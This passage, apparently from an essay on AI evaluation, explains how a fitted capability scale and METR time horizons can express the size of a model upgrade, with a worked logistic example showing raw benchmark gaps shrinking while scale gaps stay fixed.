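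Reporting how far apart the two models are on a common capability scale costs almost nothing if someone has already rated them. Ho and colleagues describe a way to build one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI uses a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, then chooses the values that best fit the models' scores:

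predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose two models are 10 points apart on the scale and s is 0.1. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability, they score 50% and 73%. On one 30 points harder, they score 5% and 12%. The gap in raw scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7, but the gap on the scale is 10 points both times. Readers could therefore use the scale to compare the size of the upgrade across trials, even if no benchmark covered all the models.

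The scale can't convert those points into minutes saved, because it is based on how models perform working alone. Specialist products may have no rating, and a general rating may not reflect how good a model is at biology or legal drafting.

Time horizons could serve the same purpose for software tasks, but researchers should report both models' horizons, since Fithian's results show that a ratio alone can mislead. They should also take both horizons from the same METR analysis. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.
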